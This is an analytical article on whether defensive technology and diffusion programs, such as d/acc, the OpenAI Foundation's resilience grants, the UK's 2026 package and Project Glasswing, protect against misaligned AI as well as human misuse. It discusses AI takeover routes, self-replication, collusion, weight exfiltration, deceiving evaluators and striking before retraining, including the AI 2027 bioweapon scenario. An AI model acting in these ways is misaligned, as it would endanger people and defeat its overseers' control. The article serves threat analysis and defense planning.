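# Do diffusion and defensive technology protect against misaligned AI, or only against human misuse?

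## What are diffusion and defense strategies, and what counts as a misaligned AI?

Diffusion and defense strategies are proposals for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) without leaving the technology to a few companies or governments. Diffusion means spreading AI capabilities to many people, companies and states. Defensive technology makes attacks fail or do less harm. Examples include air cleaning that removes viruses from a room, tests that detect a new pathogen early, and software with a mathematical proof that it lacks certain flaws. Supporters hope that a society with both could cope with widespread access to powerful AI. Much of this work assumes a human attacker, such as a terrorist who asks an AI system for help with a virus. Many AI researchers also worry about an AI system that does harm nobody asked for, and defenses built against human attackers may not stop it.

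### Where the strategy comes from

The best-known version comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum. In November 2023 he published "My techno-optimism", an essay answering a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Andreessen had argued for new enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shared much of that enthusiasm but objected that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed. Some technologies make attack easier and others make defense easier, and he did not expect the profit motive alone to favor the defensive ones.

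He called his program d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy, and differential. "Differential" refers to differential technology development, an older idea from the effective altruism movement that means speeding up technologies that lower risk relative to those that raise it.

Buterin sorted defenses into four fields, two concerning the physical world and two concerning information. At the large physical scale, he ranked resilient infrastructure above even missile defense, citing the Starlink satellites that kept Ukraine online during the war. At the microscopic scale, he wanted clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that local laboratories could make from public instructions. He divided the information fields by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense protects against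 attacks such as breaking into a digital wallet, where everybody knows who is in the wrong. People often can't agree about a misleading political post, so that falls under info defense. Its tools include Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when people from across the political spectrum approve of them.

Buterin conceded that the four fields did not yet deal with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He proposed addressing it with AI tools, and eventually brain-computer interfaces, that keep human judgment closely tied to what the AI does.

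In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) asked how an AI would take over the world and named three routes, each with a matching defense. It could hack computers (cyber defense), create a plague (biological defense), or persuade people to trust it or distrust each other (info defense). A good part of the case that d/acc protects against misaligned AI rests on this list. The list is plausible, since a hardened computer is hard for anyone to break into, human or AI. But it describes an attacker from outside, and an AI that people have already let into their computers would not need to hack them.

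The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who thought superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon for the defenses to be ready. He proposed two stopgaps to slow the danger. The first is legal liability for the users of AI and perhaps for those who build or deploy it, extending even to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. If that proved too weak, he would add a switch in industrial AI hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. The chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. This arrangement is rather centralized, although his broader program favors decentralization.

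The investor Matt Clifford, who had co-led the negotiations for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, applied the idea to startups. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) invited founders to build defensive companies at Entrepreneurs First, a firm that often backs people before they have a company. He described two responses to a dangerous technology: "blunt the spear", by banning or regulating it, or "strengthen the shield". Def/acc, short for defensive acceleration, takes the second approach. His list of threats includes pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war, and he asks founders what technology a world with billions of capable AI agents would need. His scope therefore does not exclude misaligned AI, but he doesn't explain how defensive technology would stop it. He also hardly mentions decentralization, which is half of Buterin's program.

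### Spreading and hardening are separate bets

A country could secure its hospitals and waterworks while restricting access to its best AI models, or publish every model while its hospitals run old software. Buterin (2025) objected to both approaches. He argued that diffusion without defense might prevent a dictatorship, but leaves a standing risk of catastrophe and doesn't adequately address the danger that AIs disempower humans as a whole. If defense is centrally controlled, the central authority may itself be the source of the risk. He also thought that diffusion and defense support each other, because open and decentralized societies do best where defense is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland.

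Even so, hardening and diffusion could each succeed or fail without the other. Air filters might save lives even if publishing powerful models turned out to be a mistake. Spreading AI widely might, without any new filters, produce a balance of power in which no AI system or coalition of systems could overpower humanity and the remaining systems combined. (Buterin himself doubted in 2023 that such a balance would last, since the strongest AI might improve itself and pull ahead.) Evidence that hardening works is therefore not evidence that diffusion does.

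The case for hardening depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with the resources a defender needs to stop the attack. If a thief can cut a bicycle's cable lock with cheap pliers, the balance favors the thief. A hardened steel lock costs the owner more, but the thief now needs a power tool and several noisy minutes, so the balance shifts toward the owner. The steel lock works partly by making it more likely that somebody hears the thief and calls the police, so it is less of an obstacle to a thief who doesn't mind being arrested. Because the balance depends on the attacker as well as the lock, an estimate based on human attackers may not apply to an AI.

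### Misuse, misaligned AI and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by a person who deliberately uses an AI system as a tool. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals or takes actions its developers and users did not intend. AI developers commonly draw a similar distinction. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) distinguishes four areas of risk, largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent.

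In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. One example is a system that gives human checkers a confident answer that it has learned is wrong but that will survive their scrutiny. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, where fixing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

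Shah and colleagues list hardening society, such as by rapidly patching flaws in critical infrastructure, among the measures against misuse. Against misalignment, they propose first to train the model well and then, in case the training fails, to treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach and constantly monitoring what it does. Patched infrastructure may well help against misalignment too, but these developers plan to work mainly on the model and the controls around it, which a program that hardens only the outside world would not address.

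A broader definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. For them a system is misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society, depending on the context. The system need not know that it is doing wrong. They describe two ways in which this can come about:

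- Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, and no better at being right.
- A system may also draw the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place and ignored the coin.

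Neither case involves malice. For a defender this is an awkward feature, because there may be no plot to uncover beforehand.

Loss of control occurs when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find it implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously as an outcome. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it. The system must be able to undermine human control, have a tendency to do so, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A system that can rent cloud computers has many more opportunities than a customer service chatbot, including the chance to copy itself.

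Misalignment and loss of control can therefore occur separately. A misaligned system with no access to anything important may do little damage. Conversely, a person could instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that less human control would be better. Bengio and colleagues also set aside a passive form, which involves no attack, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control.

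### Where the line blurs

Shah and colleagues, who drew up the categories, mention a case that is both misuse and misalignment, in which a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction altogether in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI. He argued that once AI systems act as agents, misusing one mostly means telling it to do something on its own, and from then on the case looks much like that of an AI that began acting without orders.

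Ngo supported this with parallels in the technical work. Monitoring users for bad requests takes much the same tools as monitoring models for bad behavior. Detecting whether a model will suddenly switch to a hidden aim resembles detecting whether somebody has planted a trigger in it.

Ngo also argued that both labels obscure who runs the AI and where it runs, which matter more. If terrorists are the likely builders of a biological weapon, that is a reason not to publish AI models. If a state's military is the likely builder, publishing may look better, since the military will have the models anyway and the defenders could use them. Similarly, a rogue system on one server in the Bahamas is a different problem from the same system serving a million customers or running throughout a major army. Ngo suggested using the term "misaligned coalition" instead, meaning a group of humans and AIs that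 tries to grab power illegitimately, whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

This is persuasive for some defenses and less so for others. A lock or a filter has the same effect on a coalition whoever or whatever its members are. But the police, and anyone who relies on threats, care a great deal whether it includes a human they can arrest. The distinction between misuse and misaligned AI is therefore worth keeping, though real cases may fall on both sides of it.

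One such case arose in February 2026, when a developer named Sigil Wen announced an AI called The Automaton. CryptoRank reported that he described it as the first AI that earns its own existence, improves itself and replicates without a human. Two days later, according to ForkLog (2026), Buterin replied that lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs was bad for the world. If the system works as Wen described it, it does not fit the definitions neatly. Its independence is not a sign of misalignment, because Wen wanted it, and releasing it is not misuse unless he meant to cause harm. If it later harmed someone in a way he did not intend, it would count as misaligned, even though a human chose to release it. Defenses that rely on AI companies containing their systems would not help here, because Wen released the system deliberately.

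### How an AI attacker might differ from a human one

At least seven assumptions about attackers become doubtful when the attacker is an AI with no human in charge. It is best to check these assumptions separately for each defense, because a difference between AI and human attackers that ruins one defense may not affect another.

- Does the defense need to know who is attacking? Police look for somebody with a name, a face and a bank account. An AI might work through stolen or rented accounts, and it is unclear what would count as having identified it: the model, the running copy, or the company that trained it.
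- Does it depend on fear of punishment? Prison and fines work on people who value their freedom and their money. A court can fine a developer, but the developer may not be the one choosing the targets.
- How quickly must the defenders react? Buterin wrote in 2023 of a superintelligent AI that might think a thousand times faster than people. Many human institutions assume that they have days.
- What happens after the defenders catch one? Bengio and colleagues count the ability to create or maintain copies and variants of itself among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. An arrest usually takes a human attacker out of action, while deleting one copy of an AI may leave others running.
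- How hard is it for the attackers to work together? Human conspirators have to find and trust each other, and any of them may talk. Copies of one model might cooperate with less friction, or they might not: in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described the empirical evidence on collusion among AI agents as limited.
- What does the attacker need in order to keep going? A person building a weapon needs materials and somewhere to work. An AI needs computers and electricity, and some money or some theft to get them. Buterin's 2023 essay repeats a well-known argument that gathering resources is a useful step toward almost any goal, so a misaligned AI might seek far more than its task requires. The same need could be its weak point, which is the thought behind the hardware switch.
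- Is the attacker already inside? Human attackers usually have to get past the wall, apart from the occasional corrupt employee. Companies and governments give AI systems passwords, access to their files and permission to act, and increasingly ask them to guard the wall as well.

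## Which attackers are funded defense programs built to stop?

A defense program may stop different attackers from the ones its funder worries about. A foundation may buy air filters because it fears terrorists, but the filters will also catch a virus that an AI system released on its own. Judging whether a program would help against misaligned AI therefore requires checking both which attackers the funder names and whether the defense works only against human attackers.

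### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience program

The largest sums come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In June 2026, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what he called AI resilience. The Foundation expects to invest over $1 billion across several programs within a year. In the longer run, it plans to put $25 billion toward AI resilience and curing diseases combined, but Zaremba did not say how much would go to each.

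He modeled the program on how societies made fire and electricity safe, with hydrants, building codes, insulated wires and circuit breakers. The comparison fits hardening in general, since a breaker trips whatever caused the overload. It fits attackers less well, because a criminal or a misaligned AI might search for the least protected system, which electricity doesn't do.

One of the program's four areas, AI's effects on young people, involves no attacker. Zaremba justified the biology spending by citing "malicious actors" and "bad actors" who could use AI to create pathogens, which is misuse. Since they might create many different pathogens, the Foundation will prioritize defenses that work against any of them. It wants to detect outbreaks early and improve protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, none of which requires knowing who made the pathogen.

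The Foundation also wants to make it harder for malicious people to obtain expertise, equipment and materials. How well this works may depend on whether the attacker is a person or an AI. A supplier that checks what is being ordered could stop an AI's order too, but one that checks only the customer's credentials might let through an AI using a respectable laboratory's account.

A filter that works against any pathogen also works against any attacker, but the same may not be true of microbial forensics, which traces an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. Moulange recommends forensics in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, largely as a deterrent, because attackers will hesitate if they expect someone to trace the weapon to them and retaliate. Much of its benefit therefore depends on the attacker fearing retaliation.

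In cybersecurity, Zaremba worried about AI's coding ability "in the wrong hands". The Foundation will focus on organizations that cannot afford the defenses large companies buy. It is also preparing for "novel security challenges" from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work), but Zaremba did not specify them.

The remaining area, model safety, covers misaligned AI. Zaremba described models that "break out", deceive people or pursue goals beyond their design. The money is for independent evaluators, public infrastructure to verify that models are safe in use, and research on making AI systems do what people intend. The Foundation evidently takes misaligned AI seriously, but as a problem to solve in the model. Zaremba did not present air filters or secured hospitals as a backup in case that work fails, although they could serve as one.

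### Britain's October 2026 package

The British government announced more than £600 million for AI ahead of its autumn Budget, as Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, reported. Some of that is for chips, startups and jobs. About £415 million is for security, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) breaks down as follows:

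- Biosecurity gets £165 million. Of this, £100 million creates an AI Biosecurity Lab, and £65 million pays for disease monitoring and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens.
- The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, gets an additional £120 million.
- A new National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre gets £70 million to search infrastructure and the wider economy for software flaws, using AI tools.
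- A National Cyber Shield, in which AI agents will help defend against cyberattacks, gets £60 million. This includes a £25 million fund for British companies.

Dan Jarvis, the security minister, described the purpose as staying ahead of "those who seek to use AI to do us harm", which again means misuse. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the new lab's purpose more broadly, citing a wide range of biological risks, including those that advances in AI make possible. The lab will start by detecting new threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments, which is useful even when there is no human attacker. The separate £65 million is narrower in a different way, because a drug for a priority pathogen may do nothing against an unlisted one, which a human or AI attacker could choose.

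OpenAI and Anthropic promised the lab up to £200 million on top of the public money, none of it in cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. The government did not name a director, site or start date, or say over how many years it would spend its own £100 million. That amount would fund a laboratory well if spent over three years, but fairly modestly over ten.

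The cyber programs followed a week in which software flaws called PHP2Shell took government websites across Europe offline. Stan reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the BBC that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. The government did not say when it would deploy the new tools or how far they would act without human oversight. Fixing flaws helps against any attacker who would have used them. The Cyber Shield may not help against every attacker, because its defensive agents could learn to recognize the habits of human intruders and miss other intruders.

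Twelve days before the Treasury's announcement, the government also addressed AI systems acting on their own. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it promised to explore changes to a cybersecurity bill to better protect hospitals and utilities against AI-related risks, including "AI loss of control", which it defined as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Two agencies are also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments normally plan for. The press release gave no funding figure for this work. Narayan's main stated ambition, however, was to make Britain one of the hardest countries "to attack using artificial intelligence", which describes someone using AI to attack rather than AI acting on its own.

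### Startups and AI companies

Entrepreneurs First's def/acc program works on a much smaller scale. Entrepreneurs First offered each company it backed $125,000 for 8 percent of the shares and another $125,000 through an agreement that converts into shares later. Microsoft added up to $350,000 in cloud credits for startups in the cohort. Clifford named "terrorists and other bad actors" with better hacking tools as a threat, and Microsoft's description of the theme also mentions AI safety. The program's theme and terms don't specify what the startups would build, so whether their defenses depend on the attacker being human will vary by company.

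The AI companies also give defenders privileged access to their models. In May 2026, OpenAI gave vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a biology model (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). In August it announced support for research against the misuse of AI to make biological weapons (Teraz.sk, *OpenAI podporí výskum proti zneužitiu AI na výrobu biologických zbraní*, 2026). The August program is about misuse. GPT-Rosalind is a tool for biodefense workers, and its value against a misaligned AI will depend on what they make with it.

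Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest of these company programs with a public record of results. It began in April 2026 and lets defenders search their software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. Besides its launch partners, it gave access to more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security.

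Anthropic's stated reason was that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps "beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". The phrase refers to people and organizations, but not only to criminals, since a careless developer whose model broke into other people's computers would also have failed to deploy it safely. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic prioritized infrastructure providers, open-source maintainers and safety testers for further access.

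A related program does depend on the attacker being human. Anthropic normally blocks dangerous hacking requests but relaxes the blocks for security professionals it has vetted. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that in a test of 50 tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards stopped all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for those with basic defensive access, and none for those with permission to simulate attacks. Vetting limits which people can use the model for hacking, so it would not stop a model that starts an attack nobody asked for, although the blocks themselves might.

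### How far fixing lags behind finding

Finding a software flaw doesn't make anyone safer, from human or AI attackers, until users install a repair. In open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, the AI first flags a possible flaw and a person checks that it is real. The finder then reports it privately to the maintainers, often volunteers, who have to write and release the repair before users can install it.

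Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that Glasswing uncovered between April and July 2026, and another 5,500 from its own scanning of open-source software up to October. It rated more than 33,000 of these as high or critical in severity. The company thinks the true total is higher, because only some of its partners answered its survey.

The later steps look much worse. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the security firm VulnCheck's analysis of the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks its open-source findings. By November 2, Anthropic had 37,966 findings and had listed 7,349 of them in the ledger. Without duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 remained. Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed and reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and it was still preparing to report the other 193. By this measure, maintainers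 had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws they knew about.

Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes to the ledger, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Over the same period, the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Patrick Garrity, who did the count, takes this as a sign that when findings wait, other people find and fix the same flaws first. Attackers could also find these flaws during the delay.

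The figure of 217 is probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article from a German website on AI, compares VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's dashboard. The dashboard lists 629 flaws that maintainers have published a repair for, whether or not they answered the report, and only 217 of those have the status "fixed". The 629 are about 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported across 680 projects, so most remained open on either count. The ledger also omits what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its analysis with an advertisement, which may explain its tone but does not make its figures wrong.

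Part of the delay comes from human checking. By October 8 Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It then launched a scanner that sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). This leaves the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing and analyzed 34. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low in severity. Some findings therefore stay unfixed because they need no fix, though curl may not be typical.

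Fixing went faster where the people who found the flaws could also repair them or had checked them carefully first. The British government's two pilots with advanced AI helped identify and fix over a thousand potential flaws in its own systems. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). KIberblick's small scanning project checks each finding before reporting it, and maintainers have repaired 80 percent of its 120 findings. These cases are too different to compare strictly, but they suggest that the shortage is in checking and repair, which more AI scanning alone would not relieve. AI can also write repairs, but The Hacker News, citing the security firms 1Password and Veracode, cautioned that these can introduce new flaws.

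Starting in 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, and 45 days for other flaws, down from 90 days for both (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The company shortened the deadlines because AI makes it more likely that someone else will discover the same flaw, as Zorz (2026) explained in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. Shorter deadlines may make maintainers work faster, but if they miss one, every attacker can read about an unfixed flaw.

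Garrity doubts that the danger is as great as Anthropic suggested, because attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 officially catalogued flaws he credits to Anthropic. This is reasonable evidence about today's criminals, who have plenty of other flaws to choose from, but weaker evidence about a misaligned AI, which might choose its targets differently.

Biodefense has a similar gap between tools and protection. Moulange, writing when GPT-5 was new, complained that researchers publish AI tools that supposedly speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers want them, have heard of them or can install them. He advised funders to give defenders early prototypes and run randomized trials to measure how much a tool improves their work. He also wanted government scientists to get the best models first. OpenAI's biodefense program and the credits for Britain's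 new lab partly meet that last request.

### Do most programs target only human misuse?

The table lists the attacker described in each program's text separately from how the defense works. The last column shows only whether the defense depends on the attacker being human. A defense that doesn't depend on this can still be too weak to stop a capable AI.

| Program | Money | Attacker named in the program's text | What it pays for | Does the defense depend on the attacker being human? |
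|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation: biology | Part of $130 million or more | Malicious people using AI | Detection, air cleaning, protective equipment, medical countermeasures, limits on access to materials | Mostly no; some access limits may |
| OpenAI Foundation: cyber | Part of the same sum | AI "in the wrong hands"; unspecified challenges from more general AI | Security for organizations with small budgets | Mostly no |
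| OpenAI Foundation: model safety | Part of the same sum | AI models that deceive people or pursue their own goals | Evaluation, verification, alignment research | No |
| UK biosecurity, including the new lab | £165 million, plus up to £200 million in credits and other support | Biological threats in general, including AI-enabled ones | Detection, vaccines, treatments | No |
| UK Cyber Shield and NERV Centre | £130 million | People who use AI to do harm | Defensive AI agents, searches for flaws | No for closing flaws; unclear for the agents |
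| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million | None in particular | Model testing, research, standards | No |
| UK planning for AI agent incidents | No sum announced | AI that evades human oversight; malicious users | Response planning, possible reporting rules | No |
| Entrepreneurs First def/acc | $250,000 per company, plus cloud credits | Terrorists and other bad actors; also powerful AI | Defensive startups | Varies |
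| Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations | Actors who may not deploy AI safely | Finding and repairing software flaws | No |

The claim that most programs target only human misuse is about half right. Most of the texts that name an attacker treat people as the main one. AI systems are the main attacker only in the OpenAI Foundation's model safety work, while the British incident planning covers both AI systems and malicious users. But most of the defenses in the table would work the same way against an AI attacker, so more of this spending could help against misaligned AI than the announcements suggest.

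The attacker a program names still matters, because it influences what defenders do first. A team that expects criminals will probably start with the flaws criminals use and test its work against human intruders. It may spend less on securing the computers that train and run AI models, or on limiting what an AI can do once a company has let it in. The programs also tend to defend the outside world mainly against people and respond to misaligned AI by studying the models. The main exceptions are Britain's planning for AI agent incidents and whatever the OpenAI Foundation does about the challenges it has not yet specified.

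The published data do not show how much money goes to each. At the start of October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to the June essay as the latest news on AI resilience and listed no resilience grants. The Foundation has given more detail about a health program of similar size, for which *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) described individual projects and who would run them. Without a similar list for resilience, readers cannot tell whether model safety is receiving most of the $130 million or very little of it. The £120 million for the AI Security Institute is also hard to break down, since the institute studies several kinds of AI risk and the Treasury did not divide the money among them. Nvidia's pledge of $250 million in computing power for British AI safety research, which Stan also reported, could shift the balance toward misaligned AI, depending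 on which research gets it. Britain is the only government whose spending appears in the table, so the pattern may not hold for the United States or China.

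## Which defenses work no matter who attacks?

An air filter is an actor-agnostic defense, meaning its effect does not depend on who or what the attacker is. Such defenses are the best argument for hardening as a protection against misaligned AI, because they work even if nobody predicts what an AI will want or notices in time that it has gone wrong.

*Option control*, an essay on preventing AI takeover, argues that if nothing an AI can do has a real chance of leading to takeover, its motives don't matter for that danger. The essay also describes the opposing view, that only another superintelligent AI could keep a superintelligent AI from getting a decisive advantage. On that view, filters and locks are not enough, however well they work against people.

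### Nested threats

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann made an early version of this argument in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written for the Foresight Institute, an emerging-technology nonprofit. They paired each of today's threats with a later, more powerful one. Biotechnology uses molecular machines like those found in nature, while advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, could produce those machines and many others. Similarly, an artificial general intelligence could do whatever today's hackers do, and more. A world that is safe against the more powerful threat in each pair is therefore also safe against the weaker one.

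A defense that stops a strong attack also stops a weaker one, but the reverse may not be true. Most current programs prepare for the weaker attacks. These programs are necessary whoever attacks, but they may not be enough to stop a misaligned AI.

Peterson and her co-authors had another reason for thinking so. They argued that even if the first general AI is perfectly contained, knowledge of how to build one will spread, and somebody will release a general AI. From then on, only the rules that other computer systems enforce will limit it, and those rules are no more reliable than those computers. This seems right, and it applies to monitoring tools and shutdown switches as much as to bank accounts.

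They also thought that researchers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program starts with no access to anything and receives an unforgeable key for each thing it needs. On an ordinary computer, a game can often read its user's tax records because the user can. Under capability-based security, a game without a key to those records couldn't read them, even if an attacker took it over completely.

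The obstacle is that the world has already built trillions of dollars' worth of software on other foundations. Peterson and colleagues hoped that secure systems could grow inside the old ones, as personal computers grew alongside mainframes before displacing them. They compared this to building codes that require owners to reinforce a house against earthquakes when they renovate it. They doubted that a disaster would speed up the change. They predicted that after a major breach, frightened organizations would spend more on familiar methods that "do not and cannot work", because experts recognize those as best practice. The large programs of 2026 fit this prediction fairly well, since they mostly repair existing software one flaw at a time.

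### Biology: how far can clean air and testing go?

The most detailed recent case is Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. It waits until they have infected almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

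Buterin objected that the AI in this story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

He again relied on clean air, early detection and stronger immunity. Germ-killing ultraviolet light would help clean the air, and with constant automatic testing, people would learn within hours that they were infected.

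Buterin estimated their combined effect using R0, the average number of people one case infects in a population with no immunity and no precautions. An outbreak grows if each case infects more than one other person on average, and dies out if it infects fewer. He guessed that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18.

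Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R0 of about 12 to 18. Buterin's defenses would divide that by 18, leaving between 0.67 and 1, so measles would die out or, at worst, hold steady. In a 2024 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, Buterin imagined a plague with an R0 of 18 that killed 45 percent of those infected after a long incubation. His defenses would only just keep that plague from growing.

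The three factors are rough guesses, and the result depends heavily on how widely people install the equipment. Suppose air cleaning reaches only half of transmission, because people also infect each other in kitchens, bedrooms and cars. Half of transmission then continues as before and the other half falls to a quarter, which leaves 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the original, a reduction by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. The combined reduction falls to 1.6 × 3 × 1.5 = 7.2, so with a disease whose R0 is 15, each case still infects about 2.1 people. At that rate, a single case would lead to about 1,500 new cases in the tenth round of infection.

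If air cleaning covered only the places where half of transmission happens, even perfect filters would at most halve the total, and each infected person would still infect about 1.7 others on average. With Buterin's other two factors in place, his fourfold air cleaning would have to reach about 93 percent of transmission to stop the disease. So to stop an outbreak altogether, decent equipment almost everywhere works better than excellent equipment only in offices and hospitals.

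The factor for quarantine is less secure than the one for air, because it requires tests that recognize the pathogen and people who stay at home when a test tells them to. PCR, the standard laboratory method during the Covid pandemic, finds only genetic sequences that its users already know to look for. Buterin therefore wants sensors that read whatever genetic material is present. Until they pick up a new pathogen, the factor of 3 is missing, which makes a large difference:

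| Air cleaning reaches | Tests recognize the pathogen? | Total reduction | New infections per case if R0 is 12 | If R0 is 15 | If R0 is 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All transmission | Yes | 18 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| All transmission | No | 6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Half of transmission | Yes | 7.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Half of transmission | No | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

Even these figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because multiplying two defenses' factors overstates their combined effect when both prevent the same infections. For example, clean office air and quarantine both prevent infections at the office, and neither does much to protect the family at home.

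Slowing an epidemic still helps a great deal, because it leaves time to notice the disease and make a vaccine. At 15 new infections per case, one case leads to 3,375 in the third round, but at 2.1 it leads to about nine. In the 2024 interview, Buterin said laboratories might detect an outbreak by checking wastewater for unusual pathogens, and analysts by watching social media for clusters of people who say they feel ill. If hobbyists and foreign governments could all run such checks, no single government could hide an outbreak. He thought that good use of public information might have revealed Covid perhaps a month earlier.

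Buterin argued that these defenses could deter an attack by making it likely to fail, a strategy called deterrence by denial. He thought an AI that already holds a powerful position would hesitate to risk it on a plague that might only partly work. He did not claim that the defenses would give humanity a clean victory. He conceded that his argument does not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules), though he thought neither could produce the sudden, complete success in the scenario. A capable attacker might also pick a pathogen that doesn't travel through the air.

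Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that events would probably be messier than his scenario, and that careful preparation could foil any particular plan, including one that uses bioweapons. He doubted that this would save humanity from a superintelligent AI that its developer and the US government both trusted, since such an AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position. Deterrence by denial also works only if the AI would lose less by waiting than by attacking with poor odds. An AI that expects its developers to retrain or replace it next month might attack anyway.

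Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how far to rely on hardening. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central system for hunting them. Kokotajlo replied that societies catch murderers because putting everyone in body armor isn't feasible, and that he would choose between the approaches case by case. Air cleaning looks like a case where hardening is feasible. Buterin complained in 2024 that governments were failing to take many such measures that required no authoritarianism and at most about $5 billion of government money.

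Clean air and sensors also depend on things outside biology. Buterin named three conditions for them to work on a large scale:

- Local authorities, human or AI, must control physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them.
- It must not be able to hack everyone's defenses at once.
- It must not dominate public discussion so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defenses.

The first depends on political choices that could go either way. He defended the other two at length because many pessimists think they are already lost.

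### Software: why might defenders win in the end?

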